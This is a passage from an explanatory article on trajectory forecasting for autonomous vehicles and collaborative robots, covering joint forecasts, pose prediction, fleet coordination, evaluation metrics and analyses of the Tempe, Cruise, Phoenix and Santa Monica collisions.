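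Wu and colleagues corrected this in existing networks with two methods that need no retraining. One merges neighbouring candidates and adds their probabilities. The other divides each recorded path among all the candidates that fit it, in proportion to how well they fit, and recalculates the probabilities from those shares. Both gave smaller distance errors than keeping the most probable candidates. These methods also matter for comfort and safety, because a planner that receives many improbable paths in no meaningful order may brake abruptly in ordinary traffic.

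Zhou and colleagues avoid surplus candidates with a network that produces a few paths in sequence. It takes the earlier paths into account so that later ones cover different manoeuvres. A version that forecasts several road users together won Waymo's 2025 challenge on interacting road users. Its scores need not add up to one, because Zhou and colleagues consider the ranking of the paths sufficient for a planner. The ranking is enough for choosing which paths to consider, but a planner that weighs a small chance of a collision against a delay needs the actual probability.

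### Separate and joint forecasts of a merge

Suppose car A is joining a motorway from a slip road, car B is in the lane A needs, and a self-driving car is behind B. Half the time A goes first and B slows down, and half the time B goes first and A waits.

Separate forecasts give A a 50% chance of going and a 50% chance of waiting, and the same for B. Each forecast is correct by itself. But if the robot's planner treats them as independent, it calculates a 25% chance that both go and crash just ahead, and a 25% chance that both wait. Neither ever happens in this example, so the planner might brake hard unnecessarily. A joint forecast instead gives probabilities to combinations, with 50% for "A goes, B eases off" and 50% for the reverse. The robot only has to be ready for B to slow down a little.

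The Waymo network produces joint forecasts because it predicts each movement from everyone's earlier movements. If A accelerates in one half-second step, the probabilities for B in the next step change. In one example from *MotionLM* (2023), the paper that introduced this design, the most probable separate forecasts have a turning vehicle collide with a cyclist, while the joint forecast has the vehicle let the cyclist pass. The paper's examples are selected scenes, so they don't show how often separate forecasts conflict.

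*Scene Transformer* (2021) found that the road users' paths overlapped less in joint forecasts than in separate ones. The joint forecasts were slightly less accurate for each individual road user, since making all the paths fit together is harder. The number of combinations also grows fast. Eight road users with six paths each have about 1.7 million combinations, so a planner cannot simply check them all.

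### Forecasting a worker's pose

A robot arm needs a forecast of where a worker's hands and elbows will be. Typically, a depth camera supplies a colour image and the distance to each point in it. A learned pose estimator finds joints such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists in the image, and the distances are used to calculate their positions in 3D. A pose with 15 joints consists of 45 numbers, three coordinates for each joint. The forecasting network predicts a series of future poses from a short series of past ones, and training compares each predicted joint position with the recorded one.

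Linking the joints is useful because people move in a coordinated way. When somebody reaches for a part, the trunk and shoulder often start to move before the hand has gone far. A network that takes all the joints as input can forecast the reach then, while a constant-velocity forecast still places the hand on the bench. For short horizons, engineers mostly use physics or filters that smooth the measurements. Longer horizons require some idea of what the worker is trying to do, and learned models are now the most common choice for them, according to Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*.

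Errors in the camera system carry over into the forecast. When the worker's body or the robot hides a hand, the pose estimator can only infer where the hand is. Even with a clear view, current tracking methods can be off by a few centimetres, according to *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025). This error is small compared with a protective separation distance of more than a metre, but large for an arm that is meant to pass close to a moving hand.

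### Forecasting how much the robot will have to slow down

A scheduler that decides what a robot arm should do next needs an estimate of how much the safety rule will slow the arm during each task, and it may not need the worker's future pose. In two papers, researchers at the Politecnico di Milano trained a network to forecast this slowdown directly.

In their test with a real robot, the arm put small boxes into four larger boxes on a table while a worker packed, inspected and refilled nearby. The safety rule slowed the arm in steps as the distance to the worker shrank, and allowed full speed only beyond 1.6 metres. The network's input was 12 numbers giving the positions of the gripper and the worker and the places each was heading for. From these it forecast the arm's average speed over the next 14 seconds, as a fraction of normal speed. Before each placement, the software ran the network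 once for every available box and chose the one with the highest forecast speed. Training used about 90 minutes of recorded work.

| How the robot chose a box | Time per task | Average speed, share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 24.7 s | 60% |
| In a fixed order | 26.8 s | 55% |
| Farthest from the worker's present position | 24.5 s | 60% |
| By the learned forecast | 18.6 s | 74% |

Using the learned forecast to choose boxes cut the time per task by a quarter compared with choosing at random. Choosing the box farthest from the worker made almost no difference because the worker soon moved, so the gain came from predicting the worker's movements. When the team replaced the boxes only after all four were full, which left the robot fewer choices, the saving was 19%. In a simulation of a similar task, it was 12%.

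The safety rule still controlled the arm's speed, so a poor forecast could lead to a slow choice but could not let the arm approach the worker faster. Forecasting was easier than it would be in many factories because the worker pressed a button at the start of each operation, which told the software where they were heading. Faroni and colleagues consider the method best suited to structured, repeatable work. It also depends on the safety rule staying the same. In simulation, networks trained on a slightly wrong version of the rule lengthened the task by 6% to 9%, although they still did better than random choice.

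The second paper compared this direct method with a network that first forecast the worker's position and then worked out the slowdown. In simulation, the two-stage network was typically off by about 27 percentage points of normal speed, compared with 7 for the better direct network. Faroni and colleagues suspect that they had too little data for the two-stage design. The result suggests that forecasting only what the decision needs works better, at least when recordings are scarce.

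### Robots that share their plans

Robots in the same fleet can exchange plans, so they do not have to predict one another's movements. In many warehouses, a central program plans all the routes. In this task, called multi-agent path finding, no two robots may occupy the same place, or travel the same stretch in opposite directions, at the same time (*FICO*, 2025).

*Learning Interaction-Aware Trajectory Predictions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhu, Martinez Claramunt and colleagues, 2021) compared shared plans with forecasts in simulations of six drones. The drones had to reach new positions, often by swapping places, while avoiding one another. They either received each other's plans, used a learned forecast, assumed constant velocity, or used a method that needs no forecast, in which each drone stayed within the region closer to itself than to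 any other drone. The table gives the number of runs with a collision, out of 50.

| Task | Shared plans | Learned forecast | Constant velocity | Own region only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap across a regular hexagon | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Swap across an irregular hexagon | 0 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| Swap in pairs | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Fly to random goals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average flight time, irregular hexagon | 5.2 s | 5.5 s | 6.0 s | 11.3 s |

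The learned forecast prevented most of the collisions that occurred with the constant-velocity forecast, without communication. Sharing plans prevented all of them. Staying in separate regions was just as safe but took about twice as long, a delay similar to that from keeping worst-case distances.

The forecasting network had learned from drones that all used the same planner, and it became unreliable when some drones followed a different rule. In the regular hexagon, the standard team had no collisions, but four of 50 runs ended in a collision when half the drones followed the separate-regions rule. Zhu and colleagues also flew three real drones around two people walking in the same space. The drones kept 0.8 metres from one another and at least 0.4 metres from the people. This was a small demonstration in a room with a motion-capture system, which tracks positions far more precisely than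 a robot's own sensors usually can. The software used the learned model only to forecast the movements of other drones, and assumed that people would keep a constant velocity.

Amazon has trained forecasting models on a much larger fleet. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from its robotics division, describes four models trained on records of robots in the company's warehouses. In the most accurate one, the input for each robot includes its state, the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest locations on the floor and the 100 nearest objects, such as shelves. The model forecasts the robot's next action, such as moving forward, turning or waiting. A hand-written rule then applies the actions one robot at a time. Each robot reserves the places it needs to pass through, and waits if another robot has already reserved one of them. Repeating these steps produces a forecast of the whole floor for 60 seconds.

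Amazon tested the models on seven days of records from seven floors that it had kept out of training. The best model's predicted paths were 8.7 metres from the true ones on average, even after an adjustment for differences in timing, which is far too inaccurate to keep two robots apart. But its estimate of how much time robots lose by getting in each other's way was off by only 3.4%, accurate enough to be useful for planning traffic.

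Although Amazon controls these robots, simulating a couple of thousand of them faster than real time would take too much computation, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*. A learned model can estimate the traffic quickly. Forecasts are also useful when robots share their plans, because a plan gives a robot's intended route but not how long it will wait behind others. An earlier Amazon model, described in Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots*, therefore used both past positions and planned routes to forecast congestion. The company tested it in simulation.

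Amazon announced that DeepFleet would improve its robots' travel time by 10%, and Amazon Science later wrote that it could already raise efficiency by that amount. Amazon did not explain in either announcement how it measured the figure. The second announcement describes assigning robots to tasks as a longer-term goal, and the DeepFleet paper describes the warehouse applications as still in development. Until Amazon publishes a comparison with and without the model, the 10% figure is weaker evidence than the much smaller test with one robot arm in Milan.

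People on a warehouse floor have no planned routes to share with robots, so Amazon's Proteus robot, which moves among employees in open areas, cannot rely on reserved floor space to stay clear of them. It needs sensors and either a forecast of their movements or a safe distance from them.

### Forecasts that depend on the robot's own action

Return to the merge, and suppose that the robot is now car A, on the slip road. If its planner receives a fixed forecast that B will keep its speed, the robot waits. But B might have eased off if the robot had begun to merge. A world model makes the forecast depend on what the robot does. The planner proposes several actions, such as accelerating, holding its speed or easing off, and the model forecasts how the scene would develop after each one. The planner scores these imagined futures and carries out the first fraction of a second of the best action.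 It then repeats the whole process with new measurements:

best action = the a with the largest Σ p(future | scene, a) · score(future)

Suppose a prompt merge scores 10 points, waiting scores 4 and a collision scores −1,000. If the predicted chance of a collision after accelerating is 0.1%, accelerating has an expected score of about 9 and the robot merges. At 1%, the expected score is slightly below zero and the robot waits. The choice changes at about 0.6%, so the planner needs accurate small probabilities, but likelihood training corrects errors least for rare events.

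Baniodeh and colleagues call joint forecasting a simple form of world modelling. In principle, a joint network can serve as a world model if the software fixes the robot's own movements to a proposed action and samples everyone else's. For their driving tests, however, they trained the network further to output movements only for the Waymo car, along a given route. The software then sampled 128 plans and chose one close to the average of the others, favouring plans that made more progress. It carried out the first tenth of a second of that plan, then repeated the process.

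Baniodeh and colleagues tested this in simulation, with both recorded road users and simulated ones that could react to the car. The number of failed scenarios fell steadily as they used more computation for training. A scenario counted as failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The result therefore shows that larger models drove more like people, but not how many collisions they avoided. Forecasts on replayed data improved along with the driving, unlike in the work of Bouzidi and colleagues. Baniodeh and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier studies having compared networks of different designs, whereas they changed only the scale of one design.

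In the driving version, the network no longer outputs forecasts for other road users. Anything it computes about a cyclist ahead stays in its internal numbers, so an engineer cannot read off whether it predicts that the cyclist will stop. The network still receives tracked objects and a map. An end-to-end system can do without those inputs too, using a single network trained as a whole to turn camera images into a driving path.

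Abdel Madjid and colleagues describe Tesla's forecasting as part of an end-to-end model that works from camera images. They contrast it with Waymo's modular structure, in which engineers can test each component separately. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, takes an approach between the two. It detects and forecasts road users in a single step and adds hand-written constraints to keep the forecasts consistent with driving rules.

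Some systems trained end to end still produce a forecast that engineers can read. Zhou and colleagues mention research systems, such as UniAD, that train forecasting and planning together. The planning part of such a system may also use internal numbers that the forecast does not reflect, so the forecast can be right while the plan is wrong, or the reverse. With a separate forecasting module, engineers can compare the logged forecast with what a pedestrian did and put a check between the forecast and the planner. If a system has no forecast to read, they have to judge it by how the whole car drives.

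## Collisions traced to wrong forecasts

When a car's software logs its forecasts, investigators can compare them with what the other road user did. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates the causes of transport accidents without assigning blame, did this for a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. For three later collisions, the main records are recall reports that the companies filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Investigators are still examining a fifth collision, in Santa Monica in January 2026, and it is not clear that a forecast was at fault.

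### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide, street-lit road. The software was driving, and a vehicle operator employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the software recorded before the crash.

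| Seconds before impact | Class the software assigned | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travels along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between staying put and travelling along the left lane |
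| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travels along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software forecast a road user's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

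Those rules account for most of the table. After each change of class, the software had only one position for the object and no speed, so it usually forecast that the object would stay put. If the class then stayed the same for another moment, the software applied the lane-following goal and forecast that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel parallel to the car. Neither forecast had her crossing the road. She was about 3 metres from the median kerb when the radar first detected her. Judging by the lane widths, she then walked roughly 9 metres to the point of impact, at an average of about 1.6 m/s. If the software had kept her earlier positions, even a constant-velocity forecast would probably have shown her entering the car's path well before she reached it.

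Classifying the pedestrian correctly might not have been enough. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and it could forecast a crossing only from their observed speed, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB found that the design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber's cars had driven that test route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

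At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 44.8 mph (20 m/s), which left plenty of room to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and stopping from that speed at that rate takes 20²/(2 × 7), or about 29 metres. Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, which lengthens the stop to about 42 metres. Even a correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact, with some 47 metres left, would have come just in time, but the software was then forecasting a bicycle riding along the next lane.

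The forecast changed 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the woman, and Uber's emergency rules took over. If preventing a collision required braking beyond the two limits, the software first suppressed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause needless hard stops. If the car still could not avoid the collision within those limits after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

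Removing the one-second pause would have made little difference under the other rules. With the slow build-up, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit her at about 35 mph. If the full 7 m/s² had been available at once, it would have hit her at a little under 20 mph. Police estimated that the SUV could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in 21 metres if the brakes had responded instantly. Only 22 metres were available, so it is unclear whether the car would have stopped in time.

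The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. It did not name the forecast as the probable cause. The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. In a test at the same time of night, a police officer could see someone in similar dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres). The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

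The board also listed contributing factors. Uber had assessed the risks poorly, rarely checked on its operators, and done too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The pedestrian, whose blood contained methamphetamine, crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona oversaw the testing too loosely. Uber relied on its operators to catch the software's errors, but its poor supervision and its decision a few months earlier to cut the operators in each car from two to one made that less likely.

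The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its system on and the sensors working perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 of them because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and it hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

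After the crash, Uber changed its forecasting rules to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It also removed the one-second suppression and let braking build up four times as fast. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, forecast her crossing and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that the changes fixed this case, though the engineers already knew what they had to fix.

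The Tempe crash is poor evidence against learned forecasts in particular, because the old rules were the kind an engineer writes by hand, and the NTSB mentions no model fitted to recordings when it describes the forecasting. A learned model would have had much the same problem if the software had kept discarding the pedestrian's track. For example, the Waymo research network described earlier uses five seconds of past movement, and a track that restarts several times in three seconds never gets that long.

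### A bendy bus and a towed pickup

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) that the bus had pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, and that the software had detected both its front and rear sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one. The software kept forecasting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car started braking too late when the bus slowed down.

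Forecasting the movement of something that has gone out of sight usually makes sense, because a pedestrian who walks behind a van is still there. The software's mistake was to give more weight to its forecast for a hidden part of the bus than to the slowing of the part in view. A following rule such as RSS does not need this forecast, because it keeps enough distance to stop if the vehicle in front brakes hard. It does need the correct speed of the bus, so it would also have failed if the software had taken that speed from its forecast for the hidden section.

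Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January 2023. The collision happened ten weeks later, when the necessary sequence occurred: a bus blocked the car's view of the bus's front section and then slowed close to the car, all within a few seconds. Cruise installed a corrected version on all 300 affected cars two days after the collision and reported no other collisions from the same cause.

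In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along a central turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. An empty Waymo car coming up behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another empty Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and caused no injuries.

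Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) says the software wrongly forecast the pickup's motion because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) adds that the problem arose when the towed vehicle's rearmost axle was steered at a sharp angle, so the vehicle never lined up behind the truck.

Waymo did not publish the path its software had forecast, but the forecast probably relied too much on the direction the pickup was pointing. Almost every vehicle on the road moves roughly along its own heading, and a model can learn this pattern from recordings as easily as an engineer can write it as a rule. A pickup towed at an angle does not fit the pattern at any point during the tow.

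Neither Cruise nor Waymo stated in its recall report whether the faulty forecast was learned, so these collisions are not evidence for or against learned models. Both companies identified the forecast itself as the fault, which the NTSB did not do for the Tempe collision.

### Errors shared across a fleet

Waymo's cars ran the same software, so once one of them had hit the pickup in Phoenix, another that approached it in the same way was likely to hit it too. A second collision would have been much less likely with human drivers. If each driver had a 1% chance of misjudging the pickup, independently of the others, the chance of two in a row misjudging it would be 1 in 10,000. The recall covered 444 vehicles, all with the same fault.

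A large fleet also meets rare situations often. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus while students were getting off. In its opening notice, NHTSA said Waymo's software had passed 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week, and partly for that reason it judged that earlier incidents of the same kind were very likely. At two million miles a week, the fleet will meet a situation that comes up once in ten million miles about every five weeks, while a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would on average meet it less than once every 800 years.

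Identical software also lets a company repair every car with one update. Cruise did that within two days. Waymo began updating its cars nine days after the Phoenix collisions and finished 32 days after them. It described such tows as exceptionally rare, but each car had the fault until it was updated. But an update can add a fault to every car, as Cruise's January release did.

A software fix can also fall short across a whole fleet. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had passed school buses with flashing red lights. It had already updated the software. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after the update. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and has received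 no citations since March 2026. A car can pass a bus illegally without making a wrong forecast, but engineers would also correct a faulty forecast with one update for every car.

### Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on video from the school and the car. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth through the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car, then went around the front of the vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo car was approaching at 17 mph from the other side of the Suburban.

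Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its software detected a pedestrian as soon as she began to come into view, and that the car braked hard to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

This collision was hardly a forecasting failure in the narrow sense. Software cannot predict the path of someone its sensors have not detected, and once she appeared there was almost no time left. Assuming a deceleration of 7 m/s², braking from 17 to 6 mph takes 0.7 seconds and 3.6 metres. Even a perfect forecast of her next steps could have helped very little.

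The car could still have allowed for a child it could not see, as Koschi's method does with phantom objects. The collision happened during school drop-off hours, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The car could have forecast from these surroundings that someone might well step out between the cars, even without seeing the girl. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution there, including whether it kept to the speed limits.

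Waymo's figures allow an estimate of the highest speed from which the car could have stopped before reaching the girl. Over a given distance, a given braking force reduces the square of the speed by the same amount whatever the starting speed. The car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, so the same braking over the same distance could have stopped it completely from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. At 15 mph, it would have stopped just short of the girl, although she might still have run into it.

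The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph school zone. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give the car's speed inside the school zone.

The accounts differ on details that affect how cautious the vehicle should have been. Waymo's statement mentions a tall SUV and a stopped vehicle but not the school. NHTSA's opening notice describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB, working from the videos, describes it as part of a queue at a stop sign. Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, reproduced as *Report 30270-13850* (2026), describes vehicles stopped in the opposing lane, which fits the NTSB's account. A double-parked car outside a school strongly suggests that a child may be getting out. A queue at a stop sign looks more like ordinary traffic, so software would have to use the place and the time of day to recognise the risk.

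The only figure for the impact speed so far, 6 mph, also comes from Waymo, in its crash report. The NTSB has not published one. If the car hit the girl faster than that, it would have had to approach at less than 16 mph to stop in time.

NHTSA asked Waymo for video of the incidents under investigation, the paths the car had planned, and the paths it had forecast for other road users. The answers are missing from the public copy of Waymo's reply, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software had forecast anything about people coming out of the queue, or how it had chosen its speed. In September 2026, the NTSB's page still described all aspects of the crash as under investigation. In November 2026, The Straits Times mentioned NHTSA's inquiry into the crash but reported no outcome.

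### Tracing a forecast in a factory

All five collisions happened on public roads, so they do not show how often wrong forecasts have hurt people in factories or warehouses. Road crashes are easier for outsiders to study because NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars and publishes the companies' recall reports.

An injury in a factory is also less likely to be traced to a forecast. In the cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, the laser scanner stops the robot regardless of any forecast, so an investigator would check the scanner's position and delay and the strength of the brakes. In the Milan experiment, the learned forecast was used only to choose the robot's next task.

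In the controller that Parma and colleagues tested, a forecast helps decide how close a robot may come to a person. To find out whether a wrong forecast caused an injury in such a system, an investigator would need a record like the one Uber's car kept, with the detected positions, the forecast and the planned movement for every moment before contact.

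## Why an accurate forecast can still cause a collision

Researchers mostly grade a forecast by its distance from the path someone took in a recording. This is quick to compute and lets them compare many models on the same data, but it doesn't account for what a robot would have done with the forecast, and an error of half a metre can be harmless or fatal depending on its direction.

### The usual scores

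The average displacement error (ADE), already used above to compare pedestrian forecasts, covers every moment of the horizon. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between forecast and true positions at the last moment only. If y_t is the true position at step t, ŷ_t the forecast position and T the number of steps:

ADE = (1/T) · Σ_t |ŷ_t − y_t|

FDE = |ŷ_T − y_T|

When a model predicts several paths, its best-of-K score (minADE_K or minFDE_K) is the smallest error among K of those paths. Benchmarks commonly set K to 5, 6, 10 or 20. The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the K paths ends within a set distance, commonly two metres, of the true final position.

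Suppose a pedestrian is four metres from a car's path and walking towards that path at 1.1 m/s. The car will reach the point where their paths cross in four seconds. One model forecasts a walking speed of 0.9 m/s and another 1.3 m/s.

| Seconds ahead | True distance from the strip | Forecast at 0.9 m/s | Forecast at 1.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 m | 3.1 m | 2.7 m |
| 2 | 1.8 m | 2.2 m | 1.4 m |
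| 3 | 0.7 m | 1.3 m | 0.1 m |
| 4 | 0.4 m inside | 0.4 m | 1.2 m inside |

Both forecasts have an ADE of 0.5 metres and an FDE of 0.8 metres, and neither counts as a miss. But a planner that brakes only for people it expects inside the strip will brake if it gets the faster forecast, and will hit the pedestrian if it gets the slower one. A later forecast could correct the mistake, but the 50 km/h car with a half-second reaction time needs 2.5 seconds to stop. The correction therefore has to come within the first 1.5 seconds, when the slower forecast is only 30 centimetres off.

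For a robot arm working near a person, researchers usually average the forecast error over the worker's joints as well. If a forecast places 14 of 15 joints exactly and one hand 30 centimetres from its true position, the mean error is 2 centimetres.

### What the best of K paths hides

Suppose a model predicts six paths for a pedestrian at the kerb. In five, with a combined probability of 99%, the pedestrian waits, and in the sixth, with a probability of 1%, they cross. If the pedestrian then crosses exactly as in the sixth path, minADE_6 is zero, a perfect score, but a planner that acts on the most probable path would have driven on. A score based on probability, such as the −log p used in training, would be worse for this model (4.6) than for one that gave the crossing a probability of 50% (0.7).

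A model can also improve its best-of-K score by scattering its guesses at random, without using any information about pedestrians. Schöller and colleagues rotated the constant-velocity forecast by random angles, mostly within 25 degrees, and scored only the best of 20 attempts. The average error fell from 0.39 to 0.28 metres, lower than the errors of two neural networks that also had 20 attempts (0.32 and 0.54).

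In the drives around Tartu, which model was most accurate depended on K, the number of paths each model predicted. Constant velocity beat all four learned models when each predicted one path, but with ten paths the best learned model's error fell from 1.87 metres to 0.92, well below constant velocity's 1.61. Zabolotnii and colleagues add that extra paths can make driving worse, because one improbable path that leads off the pavement may force the car to react to someone who is just walking along the pavement.

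A forecast with several possible paths may still omit the outcome that matters. In *Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction for Urban Driving*, a Delft dissertation, Mészáros (2026) tested joint forecasting models where road users' paths cross, and sorted the forecasts by outcome instead of measuring distances. Some models failed to forecast the right outcome even when it had become nearly inevitable. The usual distance scores, for the best or most probable path, do not show whether a model covers all the relevant outcomes.

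### Early experiments, 2019 to 2023

The constant-velocity model did well in 2019 partly because most of the 1,950 recorded pedestrians walked in nearly straight lines, which left little else to learn. When Schöller and colleagues gave their simple network only a person's latest movement instead of the full history, its error stayed about the same (0.41 metres against 0.42). Giving it the true future paths of the 12 nearest neighbours did not help either (0.44). The experiment measured only accuracy, and no robot acted on the forecasts.

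In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) tested a robot among people in a laboratory space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres, using either a learned forecast or one that assumed constant velocity. Either three people crossed the space normally, one person walked straight on without making way, or one person suddenly turned back. The best of the learned forecast's 20 paths was closer to people's actual movement than the constant-velocity forecast in all three conditions. With three people, the errors were 0.26 and 0.39 metres. However, the robot's distance from people and its time to the goal did not differ significantly between the two forecasts. Limited to one path, the learned forecast was less accurate than constant velocity in both single-person conditions. There were only 10 to 20 runs per forecast in each condition, which may have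 been too few to detect a small benefit.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners for cars in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each planner received two scores out of 100 on 1,118 scenarios. The open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives for 15 seconds and is graded on collisions, progress, comfort and rule-keeping.

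| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, others react |
|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver, learned | 82 | 50 |
| GC-PGP, learned | 83 | 55 |
| PlanCNN, learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Open, small network | 86 | 54 |
| Intelligent Driver Model, hand-written | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, hand-written | 42 | 92 |

PDM-Open came closest to the human path using only the route and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other road users. PDM-Closed forecasts that all other road users will keep a constant velocity. It simulates 15 candidate movements for four seconds each, picks the best, and brakes hard if it expects a collision within two seconds. Without the forecasts, its closed-loop score fell from 92 to 86, so even a crude forecast was useful.

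The open-loop score here grades the car's own path, not forecasts of other people. A planner that picks a different lane from the human driver loses points even if it drives safely. PDM-Closed had an advantage because it chose movements by a rule that closely resembled the benchmark's, it was given everyone's exact position, and the other vehicles were unrealistically passive. It could not change lanes.

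In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran eight forecasters of other road users' motion in a simulator with two planners, one simple and one advanced, for 50 scenarios each. The driving score combined average speed, smoothness and the share of time the car spent within a metre of someone. This score had no significant correlation with forecast error on recorded data, but it correlated strongly with error measured while the forecaster was guiding the car.

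Tran and colleagues explain this by what they call the dynamics gap. A different forecast makes the car move differently, other people respond, and the forecaster then faces situations that are not in the recording. By their calculation, this gap accounts for 77% of the mismatch between forecast accuracy and driving performance with the simple planner and 70% with the advanced one. These percentages are not meant to add up to 100, since the same calculation also attributes 70% of the mismatch with the simple planner to the use of several paths.

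Computing time also affected driving scores. With the advanced planner running in real time, constant velocity took a millisecond per forecast and had the best score, 0.753. The slowest model took a quarter of a second and scored 0.530. When the simulator ran about 30 times slower, giving the planner more time, the slowest model's score rose to 0.677 and a small neural network scored slightly higher than constant velocity.

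### Closed-loop tests in 2025 and 2026

Bouzidi and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger networks on 50 scenes in which the car and another road user would reach the same point at nearly the same time. One planner used only the most probable path of each road user. The other prepared a separate plan for each likely path and delayed choosing between them for as long as it could. An additional "oracle" forecaster returned the other road users' actual future paths, which were available because the simulator replayed their recorded movements.

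| Forecaster | Collisions, single-path planner | Collisions, planner with backup plans |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 12% | 2% |
| MTR, 65 million parameters | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini, 9 million | 16% | 2% |
| Wayformer, 15 million | 14% | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini, 4 million | 10% | 4% |
| Simple physics | 18% | 4% |

With perfect forecasts, the single-path planner still collided in six of the 50 scenes. It weighs a penalty for closeness to others against progress, and the replayed road users could not make way for it. Changing the planner made more difference than changing the forecaster. Across all eight forecasters, including two that the table omits, the single-path planner had 55 collisions in 400 runs and the other planner had 19. One collision changes a figure in the table by two percentage points, so the differences between forecasters are weak evidence.

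The rankings also depended on the planner. Simple physics tied for the best overall driving score of any real forecaster when paired with the single-path planner, but came last with the other planner. Bouzidi and colleagues suspect that forecasts that jump between manoeuvres from one moment to the next make the single-path planner drive jerkily, but Tran and colleagues had earlier found only a weak link between steady forecasts and good driving.

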